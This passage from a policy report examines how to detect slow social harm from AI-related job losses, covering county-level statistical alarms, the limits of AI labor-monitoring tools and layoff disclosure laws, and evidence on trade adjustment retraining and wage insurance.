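The alarm would miss nine out of ten such counties in the first year, and a third of them even after five years, when opioid deaths had risen by more than 70 percent. The publication delay adds at least six months. Real counts are also less predictable than the formula assumes, because one bad batch of drugs can kill several people in a week and nobody knows a county's true average in advance.

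There are more deaths from all causes, but the effect on them is proportionally much smaller. In a county of 100,000 residents with 880 deaths a year, the 1.9 percent rise after NAFTA would mean about 17 extra deaths. The standard deviation of the yearly count is √880, or about 30, so the increase would be impossible to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

Combining counties helps because the extra deaths add up faster than the random variation. With *n* counties of this size, the total increase is 17 × *n* deaths and the standard deviation is 30 × √*n*. At 13 counties, using unrounded figures, the increase is about 217 deaths and the standard deviation is 107, so the increase is just over two standard deviations. A single county would need 13 years of data to reach the same precision.

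Thirteen counties is the minimum if researchers know exactly how many deaths to expect. Even then, they would miss the increase by chance about half the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, they would need about 26. If they also had to estimate the expected number from an equally large group of unaffected counties, they would need about 51 in each group.

Early warning is even harder because the effect starts small. The rise in mortality after NAFTA averaged only 1 percent until 2000, or about 9 deaths per 100,000 people. Detecting a rise that small takes at least 46 counties, instead of 13.

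### Seventy false alarms a year

The United States has about 3,100 counties. If a statistic follows a bell curve, chance alone pushes it more than two standard deviations in the harmful direction about 2.3 percent of the time. An alarm set at that level would give false warnings in about 70 counties every year.

Suppose 100 counties are beginning to suffer and the alarm detects 10 of them in the first year. With about 68 false alarms among the other 3,000, only about one alarm in eight would be real.

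Watching more indicators produces more false alarms unless officials raise the threshold. With ten unrelated indicators, about 640 counties would have at least one false alarm each year. Real indicators tend to move together, which lowers that number, but a national recession could then set off alarms in almost every county at once.

Under a stricter rule of three standard deviations, only about four counties a year would have a false alarm on a single indicator. But the car-plant county would then need 23 opioid deaths to trigger an alarm, more than it could expect even five years after the closure. Requiring two bad years in a row would cut false alarms to about two a year but delay the warning by another year.

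Employment figures are less affected by random variation in small numbers, because payroll records cover nearly every job, but they still fluctuate as businesses open, close and move. NAFTA's early effect on the employment rate was 0.6 percentage points, or about 1 percent of all jobs if 60 percent of adults are working. In the year to March 2026, 84 of the 371 large counties with published employment changes lost at least that share of their jobs. If officials treated a drop of that size as a sign of lasting decline, most of their warnings would presumably be false alarms.

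### Pooling, fixed comparisons and smoothing

Researchers can reduce these errors by pooling counties with similar exposure. A group of 50 counties with many insurance and accounting jobs could reveal a change in death rates that no single county would. However, the pooled result doesn't show which counties need help. Pooling also works badly if the group is poorly chosen. If only half of the counties are affected, the average increase is half as large, and detecting it takes four times as many counties.

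Counties with similar industries also experience the same economic shocks, a problem that Adão and colleagues found in shift-share studies. Thirteen counties that all depend on insurance may therefore provide much less information than assumed in the calculation above.

An analyst who chooses the comparison after seeing the figures can always find some counties, among 3,100, that seem to confirm a theory. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the list of exposed counties, the comparison group, the indicators and the alarm level before they see the results. This makes the plan harder to change. If AI turned out to replace sales staff rather than accountants, a list based on accounting jobs would be wrong, and researchers would need fresh data to test a new one.

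Even a fixed comparison could miss most of the harm, because exposure to AI differs so little between regions. Suppose AI lowered the employment rate by 3.6 points in the average region and by 1.2 times as much, about 4.3 points, in the most exposed. If each point raised mortality by 1.5 percent, as after NAFTA, deaths would rise by 5.4 percent in the average region and about 6.5 percent in the most exposed, so comparing the two would show a difference of only about 1 percentage point.

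Comparing groups of workers may therefore be more useful than comparing places. For instance, analysts could compare trends in the hiring of young people in finance and health care within the same counties. That would control for anything that affects all of a county's young workers equally, such as a change in local population, but not for a slump in finance unrelated to AI.

Smoothing keeps an estimate for every county but adjusts it toward the figures for similar or neighboring ones:

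Smoothed figure = *w* × county's own figure + (1 − *w*) × average of similar counties

The weight *w* on a county's own figure is small when that figure is unreliable. Suppose the car-plant county records 20 opioid deaths while similar counties average 12. With a weight of one-half, its smoothed figure is 16. This adjustment prevents a false alarm if the extra deaths were due to chance, but if the closure caused them, it hides half of the increase and could delay the response by years. It hides less in larger counties because their own figures are more reliable and get more weight.

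More elaborate models combine several sources of data. *A Bayesian Multi-State Data Integration Approach for Estimating County-Level Prevalence* estimates opioid misuse in each county partly from local education, unemployment and access to health services. Such a model can produce estimates for counties with few records, but these estimates are a poor test of whether job losses increase opioid misuse, because a county's estimate could rise with unemployment even if nobody's drug use had changed.

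## What do today's AI monitoring systems measure, and what do they miss?

The main systems for monitoring AI's effect on work track employment, the tasks AI could do, or how people use it. None of them tracks deaths, family life, voting or local budgets. Stanford's payroll dashboard records changes in employment but not where they happen. MIT's Iceberg Index covers individual counties but doesn't record job losses.

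### Stanford's payroll dashboard

Stanford's Canaries dashboard, which tracks the falling employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, uses records from ADP, the payroll company for about one in six American workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes only firms with five unbroken years of ADP records, and only workers whose jobs it can match to an occupation code. For the five years ending in April 2026, that left 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million of these workers in November 2022.

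The lab publishes a monthly employment index for each of its five exposure groups. Each group contains about a fifth of the more than 730 occupations, but the most exposed group has 38.3 percent of the employees and the least exposed has 6.4 percent.

The dashboard is quick and detailed, but the five-year rule leaves out every firm that opened or closed during the period. If an insurer replaces some of its staff with AI and drives a rival out of business, the dashboard counts the insurer's cuts but none of the jobs lost at the rival. It also misses hiring by new companies, so it could understate or overstate job losses.

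The charts also show only a correlation. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with their broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. Causes other than AI probably explain the earlier decline. The dashboard has no such controls and measures changes from November 2022, so attributing the whole gap to AI would overstate AI's effect.

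Stanford's two companion tools reveal less about workers. The Transformation Tracker follows 12 national signs of explosive economic growth, such as the share of income going to owners of capital. In May 2026, two showed strong evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and seven showed none, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The Adoption Monitor collects surveys of how many people and firms use AI.

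### MIT's Iceberg Index

The Iceberg Index estimates how much of the work that people are paid for AI could technically do. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, started with O\*NET, a federal database of the skills that 923 occupations require. They then listed more than 13,000 AI tools and had a language model judge, from each tool's description, which of those skills the tool could perform. People reviewed the results. Finally, they weighted each occupation by its pay and number of workers. In simplified form:

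Index for a county = Σ (workers × average pay × share of skills AI can perform) ÷ Σ (workers × average pay), summed over all occupations

Job losses can lower the index. In a hypothetical county, 1,000 clerks earn $40,000 each and 1,000 nurses earn $80,000 each. If AI can perform 30 percent of the clerks' skills and 6 percent of the nurses', $16.8 million of the county's $120 million in pay is exposed, and the index is 14 percent. If employers then dismissed 300 clerks, the index would fall to about 12 percent, because clerks would earn a smaller share of the county's pay.

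For the whole country, the index is 11.7 percent, or about $1.2 trillion in pay. MIT's FAQ page, *The Iceberg Index*, says the index does not estimate job losses, how fast employers will adopt AI, or the net effect on employment. This rules out the reading in the headline of Fortune's *MIT report* (2025), that AI can already replace nearly 12 percent of the workforce.

Chopra and colleagues tested the method in two ways. Their skill profiles identified 85 percent of the career moves that workers commonly make, which suggests the profiles describe occupations well. They also sorted states into three groups by exposure and again by use of Anthropic's Claude, and 69 percent of states landed in the same group both times. Random sorting would match about a third. But this second test used a narrower index, which includes only technology jobs and covers only 2.2 percent of pay. They did not compare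 the index with job losses in either test.

Relative to states' use of Claude, the index was too high for 18 percent of them and too low for 13 percent. This difference, about nine states against seven, is too small to support the conclusion Chopra and colleagues draw from it, that the index is a leading indicator.

State scores are also close together, with Tennessee at 11.6 percent and Virginia at 12.5 percent. The paper gives Ohio's score as 11.8 percent and 11.3 percent in different places, a discrepancy about half as large as the gap between Tennessee and Virginia, so the ranking of states is less informative than it looks.

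According to MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026), Tennessee formally adopted the index in its 2026 AI Action Plan as its framework for monitoring AI's impact on workers. Fortune reported that North Carolina and Utah also use the platform. The index can help a state decide where to look for effects on workers, but it can't measure those effects. Tennessee's score would rise if software companies released new bookkeeping tools, even if no employer in the state bought them. It would fall slightly if an employer dismissed half its bookkeepers, because fewer people would hold exposed jobs.

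### Records of how people use AI

Anthropic's Economic Index is based on conversations with Claude. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymized transcripts, such as whether the conversation was for work and how much the user delegated. The company matches the conversations to O\*NET tasks and publishes the totals. Anthropic's *Economic Index geography* added figures for every state.

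These records show what people use AI for much sooner than a government survey could. But they cover only one company's products, and a clerk whose employer replaced her with AI may never appear in them. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 lists the effects on local labor markets among its suggested questions for other researchers.

A survey linked to the usage data has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) drew on about 9,700 regular users. About 30 percent of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees, and only 12 percent were women. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing a job above 60 percent. These answers measure users' fears rather than actual job losses, and the survey left out people who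 rarely or never use Claude.

Other systems rely on the same data. Stanford uses Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people delegate whole tasks to AI from those where they work alongside it. Chopra and colleagues used the records to test their index, and Digital Planet built part of its forecast on them. If Claude's users are unusual, the same error could affect all of these systems, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

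### Layoff notices, benefit claims and surveys

Official job data have wider coverage, but each source leaves out some of the people most likely to be affected. The table draws mainly on Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (August 2026).

| Source | What it records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | Mass layoffs and closures at larger employers | Remote workers, contractors, staff of small firms, people never hired |
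| Unemployment claims | People who apply for benefits | Contractors, people with no recent job, people who do not apply |
| State wage records | Employees' pay each quarter, by employer | Contractors; occupations, in most states |
| Monthly household survey | Work and job search | Too few people in most counties |
| Online job postings | Openings that employers advertise | Jobs filled by referral or promotion |

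The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice when they lay off 50 or more people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). A company could dismiss 49 people at each of ten offices, 490 in all, without giving notice. Employers send the notices to state and local governments, and no federal agency collects them.

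Unemployment claims miss many people who qualify for benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that fewer than half of the unemployed filed a claim in some years. Some who didn't file did not know they could, and some employers discourage claims because a claim can raise the employer's taxes.

The household survey includes people who don't appear in unemployment claims or layoff notices, such as contractors and graduates looking for a first job. But it samples only about 60,000 households. Spread evenly over 3,100 counties, that would be about 19 households per county, with perhaps two or three people aged 22 to 25 among them. Response rates have also fallen over the past decade.

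Even perfect employment data would not show which employers had adopted AI. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but only as a yes-or-no question. It also has records that link workers to their employers, but it does not connect those records to the survey answers. Equitable Growth concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market.

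### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

Employers' explanations for job cuts are hard to rely on because they depend on who is asking. In March 2025 New York added a question to its layoff notices about whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the cuts. National Law Review reported that more than a year later, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had cited either.

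Public announcements give the opposite impression. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, as Giella reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). The 2026 figure was 21 percent of all the cuts the firm counted. In November, the employers citing AI included insurers and consumer product makers as well as technology companies.

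Both figures could be wrong. A company that admits to replacing people with AI risks its reputation, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, so it has a reason to leave the box blank. Rice (2026) notes in *Local Economies in Motion* that a company that hired too many people after the pandemic may prefer to blame layoffs on AI, and that economists suspect this is common. Many layoffs also have several causes, and an employer may not know how many jobs it would have cut without AI.

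Challenger's total for all causes is also small, at about 680,000 cuts, or a few percent of the jobs that American employers normally cut in 11 months. The 21 percent figure therefore describes cuts that made the news, not American job losses in general.

### Which states require disclosure?

Three states now have rules on disclosing AI's role in layoffs. The table gives the latest status available for each measure.

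| Place | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Say whether technology or automation contributed, and name the technology | On the state form since March 2025 |
| Connecticut | Tell the state whether layoffs are related to AI or other technological change | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| California | Give extra information when AI or automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed September 30, 2026 |
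| New Jersey | Give 90 days' notice if AI displaces more than 25 employees; penalties of up to $3,000 per worker | Bill, August 2026 |
| Minnesota | Disclose AI's role and offer 90 days of transitional employment | Bill, August 2026 |
| Illinois, Pennsylvania | Disclose AI's role | Bills, August 2026 |
| Congress | Collect new federal data on AI and jobs (two bipartisan bills) | Proposed, August 2026 |

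The Connecticut rule comes from Senate Bill 5, described in Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). New California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so the state's WARN Act amendment would take effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment leaves the state's size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (2026) is the source for the pending state bills. At least seven states considered such measures in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*.

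The three states use different tests. New York asks whether technology "contributed" to a layoff, Connecticut whether AI is "related" to it, and California whether AI caused it. An insurer that cut 100 jobs partly because of AI and partly because of falling sales might answer yes in Connecticut and no in California. Adding up the three states' answers would therefore not produce a meaningful total.

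California's rule may be the most useful to local officials because employers must also notify local governments and workforce boards, according to Amendment's *SB951 California*. A city could learn of a mass layoff two months ahead. But none of these rules would reveal a hiring freeze. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found few layoffs but reduced hiring. If that pattern is typical, disclosure laws would miss most of AI's effect on jobs even if every employer complied.

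### No system follows the wider harm

The table shows how close each AI monitoring system comes to measuring health, family, political or fiscal outcomes.

| System | What it publishes | Closest link to social damage |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries dashboard | Employment by age, sex, occupation and AI exposure | Separate trends for men and women |
| Transformation Tracker | National signs of very fast growth | Capital's share of income, which affects tax revenue |
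| Iceberg Index | Pay for work that AI could do | Exposed pay, which is part of the tax base |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Uses of Claude and users' expectations | Conversations about medical questions or emotional support |
| Digital Planet's index | Forecast losses of jobs and income | Forecast lost income |

Separate figures for men and women are useful because men's and women's job losses had opposite effects on marriage after the China shock. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the Stanford sample, 43.8 percent of women and 32.4 percent of men are in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But the dashboard doesn't track whether these workers marry or have children. Anthropic's data on medical conversations are an even less direct measure of social damage, since an increase could simply mean that more people had started using Claude.

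Digital Planet forecasts that AI could cost American workers between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion in income. A city could use the local forecasts to estimate lost tax revenue, but the range is too wide for planning a budget because the upper figure is more than seven times the lower one.

Government agencies already publish figures on deaths, births, votes and tax receipts. To connect them to AI, researchers would need to know which places had lost which kinds of jobs. ADP's records include location, but the dashboard has no regional charts. The Iceberg Index has local estimates, but only of what work AI could do. Comparing its county scores with death rates would show whether more exposed counties have higher death rates, but it wouldn't show whether anyone there had lost a job to AI.

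### What better data would add

The most useful improvement may be to add job titles, hours and work locations to the wage records that employers already file, as some states have begun to do. Job titles would let a state see that a county's insurers were hiring fewer claims clerks, even if total employment stayed level. The state could also use the hours data to tell whether workers' earnings fell because of lower hourly pay or a shorter week. These records would still omit contractors, though tax filings could cover them after a delay of a year or more.

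The Labor Department has announced an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would work with the government's main statistical agencies to publish regular analysis of AI adoption, displaced jobs and wages. Two bills in Congress, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require new federal data on the same subject. If the hub linked the Census Bureau's survey of AI use to its employment records, researchers could check whether firms that adopted AI later hired fewer people, without relying on employers' explanations.

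Outside government, the institute proposed in FedScoop would combine school, business and government data to forecast which skills each region will need. The project behind it includes the American Enterprise Institute, Stanford and New York University. MIT Media Lab plans to extend the Iceberg Index to every ZIP code, which would show exposure in more local detail but add no information about job losses. As described, all of these proposals concern work and skills. They would make it easier to find the places losing jobs, but someone would still have to compare health, families and budgets there with those elsewhere.

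Many cities are poorly prepared to do that work themselves. At a National League of Cities forum that Rice describes, the gap leaders named most often was the lack of a citywide AI policy. One leader had no clear idea how the city was using AI. Many cities run on decade-old computer systems, and only 10 percent of mayors have assigned staff to AI. Leaders also said that local colleges were training students for jobs that did not exist nearby, while employers in health care and manufacturing could not fill vacancies.

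In Rice's account, the leaders asked for advice on using AI responsibly and for materials to give to local businesses, but not for better data on job losses. The discussion was mostly about adopting AI rather than recovering from it, so they may still have a use for such data. But a city with no one assigned to AI would struggle to interpret a county exposure score, let alone compare it with overdose deaths and tax receipts.

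## Did retraining and wage insurance help displaced workers?

Wage insurance brought older workers back to work sooner and appears to have paid for itself. The evidence on retraining is mixed. One major study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American program for workers who lost jobs to trade, found that participants earned much less than similar workers for four years. Another found that workers approved for the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Researchers have mostly studied work and pay, so it is largely unknown whether either kind of help reduced slow social damage.

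### How TAA worked

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) approved workplaces rather than individuals. If a furniture factory began laying people off in early 2006, for example, three or more workers, their union, the company or a state career center could file a petition with the Department of Labor. A supervisor assigned the petition to an investigator in Washington, who could demand confidential company records and usually decided within 60 days. To approve it, the investigator had to find that imports had cut the factory's sales, that the company had moved production abroad, or that the factory was a supplier or customer of an affected firm.

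Approval, called certification, covered workers laid off from a year before the petition to two years after the decision. If the workers filed in June 2006 and the investigator approved the petition that August, anyone the factory laid off between June 2005 and August 2008 could get help.

Each worker then chose a course. Under a 2002 law, TAA paid for up to two years of job training, plus remedial classes for those who needed them. Regular unemployment benefits usually lasted 26 weeks. TAA then paid the same weekly amount for another 26 weeks, for 52 more if the worker was still in training, and for a final 26 if the worker was taking remedial classes. The longest possible total was 130 weeks, or two and a half years.

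Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, puts the median cost at $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year for the extended benefits. TAA also covered 90 percent of the cost of moving or looking for work elsewhere, but these payments made up less than 0.1 percent of spending.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) found that only about half of eligible workers took part in the program. The share was 30 percent or less in some states and above 80 percent in others. TAA paid for training for about half of participants, or only about a quarter of eligible workers. Help could also come late. More than a quarter of participants had claimed unemployment benefits over 90 days before they became eligible for TAA.

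### From 1962 to the lapse in 2022

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and promised to help the workers who would be harmed. The first version helped almost nobody. Officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the first six years, partly because workers had to show that a trade agreement was the major cause of their layoffs. The first approvals came in November 1969, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

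Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974. About 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. Congress then cut the payments at President Reagan's request, and his administration judged petitions more strictly. The approval rate dropped from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982.

Later expansions mostly came with trade deals. NAFTA extended eligibility to workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada, and the 2002 law added a tax credit for health insurance. In 2009, during the Great Recession, Congress opened the program to service workers for the first time and made wage insurance a permanent part of it. About 280,000 workers qualified in fiscal year 2010.

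Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was far too small for the China shock. From 2004 to 2006, it covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training, while Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in total.

Congress let TAA's authority to approve new petitions lapse in July 2022. In March 2026 the program was serving only workers it had approved earlier, and the Trump administration had proposed closing it. Even before the lapse, workers who lost their jobs to AI would not have qualified unless trade was also involved.

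### Why training lowers earnings at first

Schochet and colleagues studied people in 26 states who lost factory jobs in the mid-2000s. They compared 2,054 TAA participants with 1,796 other laid-off manufacturing workers from the same areas, and weighted the second group to match the first on age, education, health, earlier pay and many other traits.

| Year after claiming benefits | Weeks worked, TAA | Weeks worked, others | Earnings, TAA | Earnings, others | Earnings gap |
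|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 25.5 | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 37.8 | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 37.1 | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 |

Training lowers earnings at first because people in full-time classes have little time for a job. Participants averaged 49 weeks in education or training, while the comparison group averaged 6. After the first year, the two groups were about equally likely to be either working or studying.

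Extended benefits also make it less urgent to find work. About a third of participants collected the payments without any training, and by the fourth year they trailed similar workers by more than the trainees did.

Many trainees then had to start again in a new line of work. Participants earned $11.70 an hour in their first new job, while comparison workers earned $13.20. By the fourth year, the gap had narrowed to 80 cents. Only 37 percent of employed participants who had trained for an occupation were working in it. Those who were earned as much per hour as similar workers, but they may have been the strongest candidates to begin with.

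Over the four years, participants earned about $37,000 less than the other group and received about $11,000 more in benefits, which left them roughly $26,000 behind. If they had then earned $3,000 a year more than the others, they would have needed almost nine more years to catch up, which is feasible at 30 but not at 60. The gap was no longer statistically significant by the middle of the third year for participants under 30, but it never closed for those aged 60 and over.

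The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited this study in urging Congress to let the TAA program expire. Mathematica, the research firm that ran the study with a partner, estimated that the program's net cost to society was $53,802 per participant, not counting any role it played in making freer trade politically possible.

### Why a second study found large gains

To separate the effect of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) from differences between workers, Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones, whether or not they enrolled. The Department of Labor assigned petitions mainly by caseload, and some investigators approved many more than others did in the same industry, so similar groups of laid-off workers could get different decisions. If an investigator's approval rate in other cases was 10 percentage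 points higher, a worker's chance of approval rose by about 6 points. Hyman linked the petitions to payroll records for about 300,000 workers.

Workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training. Ten years after approval, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than they would have without it. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and a third from higher pay. Earnings before the layoffs did not differ between the groups, which supports the comparison.

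The yearly gain shrank to zero by the tenth year, except in states where training lasted longer. Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date, although the states with longer training may have differed in other ways. From 2001 to 2007, the most common target jobs for trainees included office clerk, computer operator and transcribing-machine operator. Such clerical work is now among the most exposed to AI, which shows how hard it is to predict which occupations will be safe.

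The studies' results probably differ partly because of who enrolled. People who quickly find a good job have no reason to join TAA, so participants may have been workers who would have struggled anyway. More than 80 percent of them used up their regular unemployment benefits, compared with about 45 percent of the comparison group. When Schochet and colleagues looked only at people who had used up their benefits, TAA raised employment by the end of the fourth year and had no effect on earnings. This analysis probably makes TAA look more effective than it was, because the offer of training gave people a reason to stay on benefits.

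The Great Recession also distorted the comparison. Many workers in the comparison group found jobs before it began, while about half of the trainees finished their courses after it started. Among people who claimed benefits in 2006 or later, participants were no longer behind in the fourth year, but only because the comparison group had done worse. These participants had done no better than earlier ones.

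Hyman's study followed workers for longer, but that explains little of the disagreement between the two studies. Its gains appeared about two years after approval, and at a similar stage participants in the other study were still thousands of dollars a year behind.

The studies also measured the effect on different groups of workers. Almost any investigator would approve a plant that had plainly lost its customers to imports, so the choice of investigator mattered only in borderline cases. Hyman's estimate comes from those cases, so the benefit may have been larger or smaller for the workers whom trade hurt most clearly.

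There are reasons to doubt the size of the gain. Approval raised earnings after training by an average of $10,256 a year, for workers who had earned about $26,900 before the layoff. If only half of the approved workers enrolled, and approval did nothing for the rest, each participant gained more than $20,000 a year, or about three-quarters of their old pay, which is hard to believe for a program that usually lasted two years or less. The yearly average would also add up to about $92,000 over nine years, compared with the $50,000 total. The total counts years missing from the data as zero earnings, which may explain the difference.

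The findings on migration also conflict. Hyman found that in areas with high unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to take a job in another commuting zone. Schochet and colleagues found that about 94 percent of participants had not moved, almost the same share as in the comparison group. People can take a job in another commuting zone without moving, but probably too few do to explain the difference.

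Hyman's method better accounts for differences between workers who enroll and those who don't, so retraining probably helped some workers for several years. Even on these estimates, TAA's return to society was modest, at between 4 and 9 percent a year if raising a dollar of tax wastes 25 to 50 cents.

### Wage insurance after age 50

Wage insurance gives displaced workers a reason to accept a job that pays less than their old one. From 2009, TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over, without requiring training. It paid up to half of the difference between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. More than 30,000 workers received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each.

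Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers who were just over 50 when they were laid off with workers who were slightly younger. Both groups could get training and extended benefits, but only the older group could get wage insurance right away. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work, so the researchers measured the change at 50 among workers whose petitions the department had denied and subtracted it.

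| Two years after the layoff | Change at age 50, approved | Change at age 50, denied | Effect of wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | +16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | +14.1 points |

About half of the estimated effect comes from the workers whose petitions were denied. If the disability rules mattered less to approved workers, the true effect would be smaller. The researchers checked this at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Approved workers' employment and earnings fell at that age by about as much as denied workers' had at 50, which supports the method.

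Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared by the end of the fourth year. Over four years they earned $18,260 (about 27 percent) more, not counting the subsidy. Other ways of choosing the sample gave gains of about $12,000 to $22,000. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner.

The new jobs did not pay less, even though the subsidy made workers more willing to accept lower offers. Hyman and colleagues think this is because wage offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work. Wage insurance did not make people more likely to change industries, though its supporters had hoped it would.

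*Wage Insurance* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) explains that the program saved the government money because workers drew fewer benefits and paid more tax. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. If the government collects 20 percent of extra earnings in tax, the extra $18,260 earned per eligible worker brings in about $3,650. That covers payments of $5,600 per recipient as long as fewer than about 65 percent of eligible workers receive one. About 80 percent of workers just under 50 found another job within four years, and about a third of the jobs found by workers under 50 paid too much to qualify. On those figures, at most about 54 percent would have received a payment.

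A much larger program might not produce those savings. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so they took few jobs from anyone else. If millions of workers had wage insurance, some would get jobs that other unemployed people would have taken, and employers might offer lower pay because they knew about the subsidy.

The same rules would also miss many workers whom AI might displace. To qualify, workers usually had to earn no more than $50,000 in their new job, so an analyst who fell from $90,000 to $55,000 would get nothing. The age limit would also exclude workers in their early twenties, whose employment has fallen most in exposed occupations. It is unknown whether wage insurance would work as well for younger people, who have more years to benefit from retraining. An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman,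 Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

Tests in other countries have been less encouraging, mainly because few people used the programs. Canada offered a random sample of workers in five cities 75 percent of their lost pay for two years, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Many could not, and the effects were modest. Germany paid workers aged 50 or older half of their lost pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Researchers sent information about the program to some workers but not others. This raised awareness but barely raised enrollment, so the results were too imprecise to show whether the payments worked. Workers had to apply before starting the new job, which may have discouraged them from enrolling.

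### Did the aid protect health and families?

No study appears to have tested whether TAA or wage insurance reduced deaths. Schochet and colleagues asked TAA participants and a comparison group about their health roughly four years after the layoff. Two-thirds of each group reported good or excellent health, but 16 percent of participants had a condition that limited their work, compared with 13 percent of the comparison group. The difference could be due to participants' longer joblessness, or to chance, since the study tested dozens of outcomes.

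TAA also failed to protect participants' health coverage. Its health insurance tax credit covered 65 percent of premiums, but only about 14 percent of participants used it. Over the four years, participants spent about five more months uninsured than the comparison group, mostly because fewer of them had coverage through an employer.

A survey of this size could not have detected even a large effect on deaths. If five in every 1,000 participants died each year, about 40 of the 2,054 would die in four years. A 15 percent change, roughly the rise in mortality among laid-off Pennsylvania men, would be six deaths, about the same as normal random variation. People who die also cannot answer a follow-up survey. Linking the payroll records in Hyman's study to death records would give researchers a much better chance of finding an effect.

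Marriage rates were almost identical, at 57.4 percent of participants and 56.9 percent of the others. Participants were more likely to live in households of four or more people, possibly because lower incomes led them to share housing. The survey is a poor test of whether aid protects families. The effects of Chinese imports on marriage and births appeared among people under 40, while workers from TAA-approved plants in the wage insurance study averaged 45 years old. None of these evaluations followed the participants' children into school or work.

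### Did TAA change votes?

One of TAA's original purposes was to reduce political pressure for trade barriers, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980). Equitable Growth describes three studies that bear on whether it did.

Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, voters turned against President Bush's party more over local job losses caused by foreign competition than over other local job losses. The reaction was stronger where the government had denied Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to a larger share of applicants. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found in 25 years of data that counties with more successful TAA petitions filed fewer requests for tariff protection. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016, in both the Republican primary and the general election, where the government had approved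 a larger share of TAA petitions.

These results suggest that TAA slightly reduced the backlash against trade. But a county with a high approval rate also has few people whom the government turned down, so Trump may have done worse there either because aid reassured voters or because fewer of them were angry about refusals. If refusals explain much of the difference, a program with strict eligibility rules could leave some voters angrier than no program would.

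TAA reached too few workers to have changed many votes directly. Equitable Growth suggests that TAA's failures may have worsened the backlash by making people feel that promises had been broken. None of the three studies examined wage insurance, so nobody knows whether returning to work sooner makes displaced workers less likely to lose trust in government.

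## Did income support and regional investment protect communities?

In East Germany after 1990, very large transfers protected most people's incomes, and death rates eventually fell even though about a third of jobs disappeared. The transfers did not bring the jobs back quickly, and more than a decade later, people who had lost jobs still trusted others less. Evidence from Brazil suggests more directly that unemployment insurance protects health. Subsidies to employers have a weaker record, partly because firms would have created many of the jobs anyway.

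Aid to a region can replace lost income, restore work, or keep enough people there to support its schools, shops and services. Achieving one of these aims may not achieve the others. A pension replaces a laid-off machinist's pay without creating a job. Moving away for better work helps the machinist but leaves the town with one fewer taxpayer.

### Incomes rose while jobs disappeared

In July 1990 East Germany adopted the West German currency at an exchange rate of one to one, which made its factories far too expensive to compete. The two countries united that October. A government agency, the Treuhand, took over thousands of state-owned companies and sold or closed them.

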